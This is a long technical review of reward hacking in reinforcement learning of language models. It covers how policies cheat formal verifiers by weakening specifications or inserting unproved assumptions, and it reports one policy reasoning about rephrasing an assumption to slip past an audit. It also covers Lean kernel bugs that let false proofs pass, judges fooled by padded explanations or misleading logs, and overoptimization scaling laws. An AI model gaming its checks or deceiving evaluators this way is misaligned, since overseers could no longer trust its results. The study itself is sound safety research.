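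The specification states what must hold before and after the program runs. The program also needs proof annotations, such as loop invariants, which stay true on every pass through a loop. The verifier turns all this into a list of claims to prove, called obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. Ma and his co-authors gave the policy two tasks. In annotation repair, it received a correct program and had to write the missing annotations. In code generation, it received only the specification and had to write both the program and its proof.

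A policy can cheat a verifier by weakening the specification or by inserting a statement that makes the verifier assume what it should prove. The researchers audited every submission by comparing its specification with the original and searching for forbidden statements. A submission earned between 0 and 1 for the share of obligations it met, and 2 more points for a complete proof. It lost 1 point for a changed specification and 3 for an unproved assumption. Under this scoring, an honest partial proof always scored at least as well as a dishonest complete one. The researchers also fixed the number of obligations in advance so that a policy could not raise its share by adding trivial ones.

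The hardest task was annotation repair on SWE-Proof, a benchmark that models real changes to Python projects. With a 35-billion-parameter policy, the share of held-out problems verified rose from 3.1 to 68.8 percent. On code generation for the same benchmark, it rose from 56.3 to 100 percent. Across the reported runs, the training reward and the held-out rate rose together, with no sign of overoptimization.

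This is encouraging, but the held-out rate comes from the same verifier and audit, applied to new problems. It shows that the skill carries over to those problems, but it could not reveal an exploit that passes both checks. The researchers also point out that the audit's search for forbidden statements is only as good as the list of them. In one episode where the specification was impossible to satisfy, the policy inserted an unchecked assumption and the verifier reported every obligation proved, but the audit caught the assumption. In the next turn, the policy reasoned about whether a differently phrased assumption would get past the check.

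Even when the verdict is sound, other parts of the training method can also fail. In an earlier version of the method, the researchers trained a second network to predict the reward and used its predictions in the updates. The training reward went up while the held-out rate went down. They concluded that the second network had learned to predict the large penalties well and the partial credit badly, so the updates mostly taught the policy to avoid penalties.

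The compute figures support the view that the budget can stay fixed. Throughout training, each Dafny check had a limit of 30 seconds and each Nagini check 90 seconds. A training step for the largest policy on the Dafny tasks took about an hour, and less than a sixth of that was spent computing rewards. The judge counted a check that ran out of time as a failure, so a small budget denies the policy some credit for correct programs that are slow to verify, but does not reward incorrect ones.

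### Flawed statements and checker bugs

That holds only if the statement to be proved is the right one and the checker has no bugs, and each condition has failed in documented cases.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) is a model that writes proofs in Lean. In a 2025 discussion on the Lean Zulip, a forum for Lean users, one participant reported that it had "proved" a competition problem that someone had translated into Lean incorrectly. The proof derived a contradiction, from which anything follows. The participant suspected that the model had learned to exploit such errors during reinforcement learning, though nobody in the discussion had evidence from the training run. A bad statement has to be corrected only once, but until then, spending more compute on checking the proof cannot catch the error.

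The same model also produced three wrong proofs that triggered a bug hiding Lean's error messages, so the file seemed to pass although Lean had never accepted the theorem. According to a Lean Zulip thread, DeepSeek would have caught this by checking afterwards that the theorem was present. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, suspected the model's proofs on a set of university competition problems were invalid for a similar reason. On the easier benchmark, a Lean Zulip commenter expected the correction to reduce the number of solved problems by only one.

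A later audit suggests that statements are the weaker point. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu rechecked 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, and all of them passed Lean's kernel, the small core program that makes the final check of every proof. But an automated comparison rated 15.2 percent of the statements in one DeepSeek test set as poor matches for the original problems. The comparison scores similarity of meaning and can be wrong about individual problems, although experts found a similar rate by hand. A poor match is not in itself an exploit, because a model can prove the wrong theorem without gaming the reward.

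The kernel has had bugs too. Patrick Hulin found one in July 2026 with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). It let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but it did not affect the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. A bug that Ramana Kumar found the same month did affect that procedure. According to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar used AI assistance to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and published it. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report.

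People found these bugs by searching for them with AI tools, and there is no published case of a policy learning a kernel exploit during training. But a policy that found such a bug during a run could have earned a reward of 1 for any theorem.

Running several independent kernels makes this harder and takes little compute. Lean (2026) hosts a public collection of them, on the reasoning that disagreement exposes bugs that no kernel would catch alone. In Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a case in that collection, most of the checkers rejected a bad proof in under a tenth of a second, although large proofs take longer. However, kernels are less independent than rounds of Freivalds' check, because rerunning a kernel gives the same verdict and different kernels can have bugs that let through the same bad proof. The release notes for Lean describe a bogus proof that an independent kernel called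 nanoda also accepted. Kumar's bug was absent from nanoda, but he showed that a single proof could exploit it together with a separate bug in nanoda, according to the notes for Lean (2026).

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners bet 256 dollars on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention. Both expect AI models to cheat. Max, who bets that it will happen, argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and that nobody can guarantee security. Thomas, who writes software that extends Lean, replies that cheats tend to be brittle and that experts can inspect a suspicious proof from many angles. This argument is weaker for training, because the model is rewarded long before any expert looks at the proof. Developers would have to automate those inspections and run them on every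 accepted proof, or at least on a sample.

On the Lean Zulip, Jason Rute doubted that there will always be bugs to exploit, because a well-designed checker leaves only a small amount of heavily inspected code to attack. If he is right, keeping the checker safe mostly takes one-time engineering work, and the compute per proof hardly changes.

### Whether the gap has reversed for coding agents

If the Qwen Team is right that checking is becoming harder than producing for coding agents, this view applies to a shrinking part of training. The claim is plausible where a judge must decide whether a finished code change matches a user's vague request. Defenders of a fixed budget can reply that developers can write the specification or the tests before training, and require the policy to submit evidence that a program can check with little compute. The policy then has to write the proof as part of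 its answer. The time needed to check each answer still grows with the length of the program and its proof, but it has no reason to grow with the number of rollouts.

The results of Ma and colleagues partly support this reply. In one experiment, the policy had to repair a real software project and also write a verified model of the required behavior. In a run where a second, frozen model helped with the proofs, the share of held-out issues whose repair passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6 to 72.5 percent. Without that helper, there was no clear trend. But the verifier checked only the model of the behavior, while the tests checked the repair itself. The experiment therefore shows that proof and repair can improve together, but not whether a verifier could replace the tests.

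Preparing the specifications also takes work, which can be substantial in a small run. Based on the reported training settings, each SWE-Proof problem appeared in between 35 and 120 rollouts. If writing one specification took as much compute as 50 rollouts, it would add the compute of 0.4 to 1.4 rollouts to each rollout. More training on the same problems would shrink that share, but new problems would need new specifications. Letting the policy write its own specifications would save this work, but Ma and his co-authors cite studies in which models that did so wrote weakened ones.

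Nobody knows how to state some requirements formally. Reddy M and Karmakar give the example of a claim that a drug target is promising. They also warn that formats designed for checking may exclude valid answers. Theorems about debate between AI models are meant to extend low-compute checking to claims too large for one judge to verify alone, but they also require a definite claim to start from. There may be no such claim for a request such as making a program pleasant to use.

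## The view that information and restraint matter more than judge compute

A proof checker needs little compute because each submission contains everything the verdict depends on. Many judges have less information. They may see a final answer but not how the policy reached it, or apply a criterion that leaves out part of what the developer wanted. People who hold this view argue that extra compute fixes neither problem, and that developers should instead give the judge better information and limit how strongly training optimizes the policy against it.

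### Why an incomplete reward can be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are the average rewards that a policy earns under the two functions, this means that policies π and π′ exist with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

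In their example, a robot cleans three rooms that its owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and true rewards never rank two fixed plans in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable. This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 and 1.9 on average, so the worse plan gets the higher proxy reward.

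Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include every small variation on some policy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all those policies exactly as the true reward does, or when either reward rates them all the same. This happens because both average rewards are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward has one direction of steepest increase. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

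The proof applies however the proxy is computed, so it also covers a larger judge unless that judge ranks policies perfectly. However, under its definition, a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and others, under which a proxy correlated with the true reward is hackable only if maximizing it gives a worse result than some reference policy.

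The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a language model. A network can express only a tiny part of all possible policies, and that part need not include every small variation on any policy in it. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. For infinite sets that don't include every small variation, they give one example that allows such a proxy and one that doesn't.

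### What the judge would have needed to see

If a judge lacks the information to tell two answers apart, it will give them the same score on average, however long it reasons. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes small examples in which an agent installs software and a human evaluator sees only the log file. In one, training favors a policy whose logs lead the evaluator to overestimate how well it did. In another, the agent chooses a worse way of working so that the evaluator will not underestimate it.

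Arunkumar and colleagues built a task that let them measure exactly what a judge misses. A short program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features of the request, such as the tool and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers tabulated every decision. For each one, they computed the minimal sufficient reasons, the smallest sets of features that settle the decision regardless of the other features. An explanation earns a high gold reward if it cites the features in such a reason and few others.

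Before any training, they compared judges by selection error, the probability that a judge prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The judge that checked only the decision had an error of 0.504, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. To do better, it would have needed access to the features the explanation cited and the rules that determine which of those features matter.

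A second judge had both pieces of information but applied the wrong criterion. It checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and an explanation that cites everything always passes that check. Its selection error was 0.208. In one training run, an explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and the judge scored it 1.00 against a gold reward of 0.55. Penalizing irrelevant features would have used the same table and almost no extra compute. A rubric that omits a criterion has the same weakness.

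Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each judge. The policy started with a gold reward of 0.731 on decision programs it had not trained on. Training against the exact reward raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Training against the judge with the wrong criterion lowered it to 0.667, while that judge scored it 0.940. The judge with too little information, which checked only the decision, soon gave every rollout full marks. This mostly stopped the policy from learning, since 137 of the 150 steps produced no update, and the gold reward ended at 0.714.

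When the researchers deleted one rule from the judge's copy of the program, the judge still ranked most explanations correctly, so the policies finished at 0.875 and 0.840, about as well as those trained on the exact reward.

In a second implementation, training with the judge that had the wrong criterion produced a lower gold reward than training on the exact reward in all ten runs. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The experiment is good evidence that a missing criterion can mislead training, but it only weakly indicates how much damage to expect on other tasks.

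### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the set of possible policies or by controlling the optimization. The KL penalty described earlier is one way to do this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the objective is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

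where r(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is usually the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best policy under this objective would multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results to sum to one. For example, if β is 0.2 and the judge gives a score of 1 to correct answers and to one exploit, and 0 to everything else, a score of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by about 148. A policy that starts out correct once in 100 answers and uses the exploit once in 10,000 would end up correct about 60 percent of the time and use the exploit 0.6 percent of the time. If the starting rates were swapped, it would end up using the exploit about 60 percent of the time.

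When every accepted answer earns the same score, the penalty limits how much more likely correct answers and exploits can each become, but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. This helps if the starting policy mostly gives honest answers. The penalty helps less when the exploit scores higher than honest work. If the exploit earns 0.9 and a correct answer 0.6, the ratio of exploits to correct answers grows by a factor of 4.5 at a penalty strength of β = 0.2 and about 400 at β = 0.05. In practice a penalty may not help at all. Liu and colleagues found that none of the strengths they tried stopped a policy from exploiting one of their judges.

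Early stopping restrains training by ending it when there are signs of exploitation. The sign must not be the judge's own score. In Arunkumar and colleagues' runs, the policies that learned to pad their explanations cited noticeably more features within the first third of training, though their explanations were not unusually long. The researchers had predicted this sign because they knew what the judge overlooked. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when an automatic detector found hacking produced a 7-billion-parameter model that GPT-4 graded as better than one trained with a KL penalty.

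### Finding the weak points before training

A developer who knew which flaw a policy would find could fix it before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether that flaw can be predicted. They studied 14 known families of empty or manipulative answers to math problems. For each family, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it, and they called the product of these two rates the exposure. If the policy gives an answer 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, that answer earns about five rewards in a step with 256 rollouts.

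The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 runs against seven judges, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of them. The first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and each pattern collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took over. The researchers recorded predictions before ten further runs and named the first exploit correctly in nine.

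A judge's size was a poor predictor of how easily it could be fooled. The smallest judge, a half-billion-parameter model specialized in checking answers, accepted each test string on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and no policy exploited it. A general-purpose judge with 7 billion parameters accepted one of the strings on 86 percent of problems, and another with 35 billion accepted one on 85 percent. Accuracy on ordinary answers was no better a predictor. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (0.979 against 0.933) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one was exploited in a single run.

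The test needs little compute, since the researchers estimated what the policy would produce from 4,000 samples, about 5 percent of the rollouts in one run. Acting on the result is harder. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, but the policy exploited another one instead, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Fixing one weakness therefore helps little if the judge has others with similar exposure.

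The predictions also depend on an artificial starting point. The untrained policy gave answers from these families only 19 times in 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on data that contained them. Three control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps. At the natural rate, the policy would earn at most about 0.03 such rewards per step. If a pattern still needed a few hundred rewards to take hold, that would take thousands of steps, which larger training runs may well reach. A stronger policy may also discover patterns that are not on the list.

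### Whether more training can make up for a worse judge

If errors in the judge only slowed learning, developers could compensate by training for longer and would not need a better judge. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for random errors. Their judge accepts correct answers at one rate and wrong answers at another, regardless of what the answers say. Let J be the first rate minus the second, w the share of answers that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the judge's scores. In their simplified model of GRPO, w changes at the rate

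−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

As long as J is positive, w shrinks toward zero. At J = 0 learning stops, and below zero the policy gets worse.

Judge errors can slow learning by a large factor. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 30 percent of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30 percent of wrong ones, so that J = 0.4. Under the formula, a policy that starts with half its answers wrong needs about six times as many steps as with a perfect judge to reach 1 percent wrong, and about 18 times as many to reach 0.1 percent. The slowdown grows mostly because of the wrong rejections. If the judge still accepted 30 percent of wrong answers but never rejected a correct one, the slowdown late in training would be a constant factor of about 1.2.

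Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested how well extra training compute can make up for judge errors. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, using an exact checker whose verdicts they flipped at random. They varied the false acceptance and false rejection rates from 0 to 50 percent and measured compute by the number of rollouts per prompt (8, 16 or 32). More rollouts raised accuracy at every error level, but the gap between good and bad judges remained.

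In the fitted curve for the larger model, accuracy rises by about 3.4 percentage points with each doubling of rollouts, and it is about 18 points lower with a judge whose error rates are both 40 percent than with a perfect judge. Closing that gap with rollouts alone would take about 36 times as many, if the trend continued that far. In an additional experiment with equal rates of both errors, the larger model did better with 30 percent errors and 64 rollouts than with a perfect judge and 4 rollouts. Extra compute can therefore make up for random errors, but it takes a lot.

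These results don't refute the theory, which describes unlimited training. Each run made a single pass through the data with one random seed, and a policy improving at the slow rate in the formula could easily look as if it had stopped. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude, in agreement with the theory, that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances. But their fitted curve implies that a judge with about 27 percent false rejections and no false acceptances would lead to accuracy 8 points higher than a perfect judge would. That is hard to believe, so the curve is probably unreliable at low error rates.

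Another proposal is to correct the judge's errors mathematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives updates that, on average, match those from a perfect judge when the two error rates are known. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect as a change in learning rate. This makes sense if the correction only shifts and scales every score by the same amounts, because such a correction adds no information about which accepted answers were wrong.

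Both the theory and the experiment leave out errors that the policy can learn to cause. When Egashira and colleagues used a judge that accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so J had fallen almost to zero and learning stalled. Neither result shows whether developers should improve a judge with more compute or better information, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the policy's compute and set the judge's accuracy by hand.

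### The reply: restraint gives up capability and information takes compute

People who want to scale the judge can object that restraint works by preventing learning. In the example with β = 0.2, the penalty that kept the exploit below 1 percent also left about 40 percent of answers wrong. On a problem that the starting policy solves once in 10,000 tries, the same penalty would cap the success rate at about 1.5 percent. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on problems that the starting policy rarely solved, not on the easier set. A developer could avoid the risk by dropping the hard problems, but then the policy would not learn from them.

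A penalty also preserves the starting policy's tendency to produce bad outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that with any KL penalty, a policy trained close to its optimum can make bad outputs rarer only by giving up some average reward, net of the penalty. Early stopping has a similar drawback, since it also ends any real improvement still under way.

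The other reply is that a judge can often obtain the missing information by using more compute. An evaluator who doubts an installation log can rerun the installation, which takes about as much compute as the agent used. Arunkumar and colleagues computed the decisive information in their experiment. To find the minimal reasons for one decision, they had to check up to 1,024 subsets of the ten features, and 20 features would give about a million. They also have a method that works from the rules and avoids this enumeration.

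In one run, a language model replaced the program that picked out the cited features, and the policy did about as well as with the exact reward (0.865 against an average of 0.871). The run took 16.2 hours instead of the usual 75 minutes or so, but this difference overstates the extra compute because most of it was time spent waiting for replies from a commercial service.

This reply shows that information and compute overlap, but it doesn't show that the judge budget must rise with optimization pressure. The researchers could compute the reasons for each decision once and reuse them, and the compute needed to rerun an installation depends on the size of the task. The budget would have to rise if training led the policy to attempt longer tasks or hide its errors better. Some information is also unavailable at any budget, such as what a user meant by an ambiguous request that nobody asked them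 to clarify.

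## Measuring search and scrutiny in the same units

To test whether a judge's compute must rise with optimization pressure, researchers need to measure both, preferably in the same unit. Developers chose most of the units in use for convenience, and each leaves something out.

### What each unit leaves out

Developers usually count search in training steps. One step may cover eight rollouts or several thousand, so rollouts are a better count, but a rollout can be a one-line answer or a long session by a software agent. Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic operations a computer carries out, accounts for differences in both the number and length of rollouts, but the total doesn't show how the compute was used. A run that spends most of its FLOPs on prompts where every rollout gets the same score puts hardly any pressure on the judge.

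KL divergence does not measure compute. Gao and colleagues also point out that a change unrelated to the reward raises the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and add very few nats.

A judge's parameters, thinking tokens and votes all convert into FLOPs, since the compute for one verdict is roughly proportional to the product of the three. FLOPs are useful for working out what share of a run goes to judging, but they are a poor guide to what the judge catches, as the results of Lyu and colleagues on judge size showed. The number of comparisons a judge was trained on measures how much it had a chance to learn, whatever its size.

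Accuracy is the measure closest to what matters and the easiest to misread. Reddy M and Karmakar rescaled a language-model judge's scores using the results of real program tests, which cut its average error on new problems by about 30 percent. The rescaling left the order of the answers unchanged, so the judge kept picking the same ones. On the incorrect programs the judge overrated most, the gap between its score and the true score grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

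Other scales include Elo ratings, based on how often an overseer beats the model it oversees, and the compute that attackers and defenders each use. The theory is most developed for nats.

### The price of selection in nats

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case. Rank all the answers that the starting policy might give by the judge's score, and let u be the fraction that score below a particular answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has u below some value x only if all n do, which happens with probability x^n, so its probability density is n·u^(n−1). This density is also the factor by which selection makes each answer more probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers, and the average of log u for those answers is −1/n, so

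KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4,096 this is 8.32 − 1.00, or about 7.3 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper limit. The formula is accurate when every answer has its own score and the policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n samples. In the paper's counterexample, the policy has two equally likely answers, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

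If a pass/fail judge passes one answer in 20 and selection picks at random among those that pass, the KL divergence can't exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats. Once one answer has passed, more samples add no pressure. This limits how far selection can go, but the answers that pass already include any bad ones the judge misses.

Nats can also measure a judge's scrutiny, by how much optimization it takes to reach a blind spot. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* considers a policy that keeps sampling until an answer falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence of that procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Reaching a blind spot this way therefore takes log(1/e) nats if it makes up a fraction e of the starting policy's answers, which is 6.9 nats for e = 0.001. Best-of-4,096 applies 7.3 nats and would find that blind spot 98 percent of the time. Best-of-n is likely to find a blind spot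 roughly when log n exceeds log(1/e).

This covers exploits that either work or don't. Many judges give graded scores with errors of every size, and for those the theory comes from statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied analysts who compute many estimates from one dataset and report the most striking. If the noise in each estimate has no heavier tails than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the reported value overstates the truth by at most

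σ × √(2I)

on average, where I is the mutual information in nats between the noise and the choice of what to report. It is zero if the analyst chose in advance, and log n if the analyst picks the largest of n similar estimates.

The same bound applies to a judge, with answers in place of the estimates and the judge's errors in place of the noise. Picking the best of 4,096 answers can overstate quality by at most about 4.1σ. Squaring the number of samples, to nearly 17 million, raises that limit by only 41 percent. Searching for answers that exploit errors of this kind therefore has strongly diminishing returns, and most of the laws below contain the same square root.

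### How far a policy can move before gold reward falls

Later work builds on experiments by Gao and colleagues. Their 1.2-billion-parameter policy had first learned to imitate human-written answers. The gold reward model compared 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, and the researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against each proxy, by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or by best-of-n.

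They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fit. For best-of-n,

R = d × (α − β·d)

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d × (α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, α describes how fast gold reward climbs, and β describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/2β with a gain of α²/4β, and it returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

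A small change in β can greatly change the number of samples at which best-of-n peaks. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. If a better judge lowers β to 0.15, the peak moves to 11.1 nats, or about 180,000 samples.

Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They picked it after trying several, and it can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) fit this formula to methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate judge. The formula fit much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence, but only about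 as well as a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula.

Larger judges withstood more optimization. As the number of parameters in the proxy rose, β fell smoothly, by roughly equal amounts for each tenfold increase in size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit all sizes, so β alone described the benefit of a larger judge. This is the most direct evidence that using more compute per verdict allows more optimization. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because it would bring β to zero at some finite size, and no amount of training could overoptimize a judge larger than that.

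More training data also helped. A proxy with 12 million parameters learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but above that number, more comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once, which used more compute but added no information, made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially.

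Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can't be used to compare optimization pressure across methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same rise or fall in gold reward. Without a KL penalty, each doubling of the training steps roughly quadrupled the KL divergence, while doubling n in best-of-n adds only about 0.7 nats. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

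A judge may not need to grow just because the policy does. When Gao and his co-authors replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy gained less because it started out better. But they compared only two sizes, and they note that their models were too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, so the pattern may not hold for stronger ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that models with 1 billion parameters overoptimized almost at once, and models with 6.9 billion much less. In their methods the policy also acts as the judge, so the result doesn't show whether size mattered for the policy's role or the judge's.

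Gao and his co-authors also estimated the effect of replacing the judge during training. If developers train k reward models in turn, each covering an equal part of the distance, the formula predicts a gain of β·d·log k over a single frozen judge. This assumes that α and β are the same for each model, which the paper didn't test. If this holds, a judge of constant size can support more optimization as long as developers keep supplying new comparisons.

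### How much search a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. There are many possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A judge learns about them only from M comparisons between pairs. For any one prompt, a random fraction p of all answers is relevant. If K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, its average gain in gold reward is at most about

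σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

So the gain depends on whichever is smaller, the nats of search or the nats of knowledge that the comparisons provide.

The proof sets two separate limits. A policy that knew nothing about the rewards would get an average answer. By a standard inequality for KL divergence, a policy within K nats of that one can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 over it for every positive t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K), the same square root as in Russo and Zou's bound.

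The other limit depends on how many answers the judge has compared, not on K. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The judge has no information about any other answer, so choosing one yields an average reward. The policy can't do better than pick the best of the 2pM relevant answers, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

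The number of comparisons needed rises steeply with K. With p = 1, the rounded formula gives a minimum of about 22,000 comparisons for a KL divergence of 10 nats and about 485 million for 20 nats. The exact bound halves both figures. Aouad and his co-authors prove that a judge can reach such gains with a scheme that needs more comparisons, because its log term is log(p√(2M)). That scheme takes about 243 million comparisons for 10 nats. The true requirement lies between the exact bound and the number this scheme needs.

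Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, so the same results can be stated in samples. The number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to n, and it grows with the square of n in the scheme that Aouad and colleagues construct. If only a thousandth of the answers are relevant to a given prompt, the minimum number of comparisons is a thousand times larger.

M is a quantity of training data. Developers collect the comparisons and train the judge on them once, and a judge trained on 485 million comparisons uses the same compute per verdict as a judge of the same size trained on 22,000. In the model, the bound holds even if the policy can use the comparisons directly, with unlimited computation. This supports the view that information is the limit. The formula has no implications for judge compute budgets unless a judge needs to be larger to absorb more data.

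The theory also doesn't predict a fall in gold reward. In the construction, the judge scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so answers the comparisons give no information about get an average score. When a policy is optimized against this judge, its average gold reward equals its average judge score, and its gain stops growing beyond log(pM) nats. On this account, overoptimization comes from judges that score unfamiliar answers with more confidence than their data justify.

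To test the formula, Aouad and co-authors used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on new prompts, with n up to 8,192. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in that peak. When noise changed a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 percent.

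The fits are good, but they don't clearly distinguish the square root of log M from log M, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over the range tested. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variance and log M explained 99.0 percent. The fits do rule out a gain that rises in proportion to M or to the square root of M. If the constant a were zero, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40 percent.

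The experiment doesn't confirm the numbers for p = 1. Best-of-8,192 uses at most 8 nats, and with p = 1 the data limit would stop mattering at about 3,000 comparisons, but the peak kept rising up to 300,000. Either p is far below 1 or real judges learn much less from each comparison than an ideal one. Real judges also start with knowledge from earlier training on text, which the model leaves out. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so their formula still needs testing on actual policy training.

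### Why the largest errors decide the outcome

The bounds with a square root assume that very large errors are very rare. The loss is mild when a judge's errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that if a judge's scores and the gold reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ, best-of-n gains ρ times as much as it would with a perfect judge, for every n. This is because the part of quality that the scores don't capture is independent of which sample is chosen, so it averages to zero. In their simulation with ρ = 0.5 and n = 4,096, best-of-n achieved 50.2 percent of the gain it would have had with a perfect judge.

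Gold reward never falls in this model. A weak judge only makes search less efficient. When n is very large, a judge with correlation ρ needs about n^(1/ρ²) samples to match a perfect judge with n samples, or n⁴ when ρ = 0.5. This formula overestimates the number needed at practical sizes. For example, a judge with ρ = 0.5 needs just under 3,000 samples to match a perfect judge's best of 16, while the formula gives 65,536.

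Real errors don't follow this model closely. In the larger of the two experiments with short programs, the simple statistical judge, with a correlation of about 0.5, kept 94 percent of the perfect judge's gain at low pressure but only 32 percent at n = 4,096. A stronger judge, with a correlation of about 0.77, fell to 59 percent. In another experiment, a language model scored Python programs without running them. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true results, yet it kept 74 percent of the possible gain at n = 32. A version of the formula based on the judge's rankings rather than its scores predicted that case with a median error of 4 percent. This version did worse on the short programs because the judge's errors there depended on program features that selection could favor.

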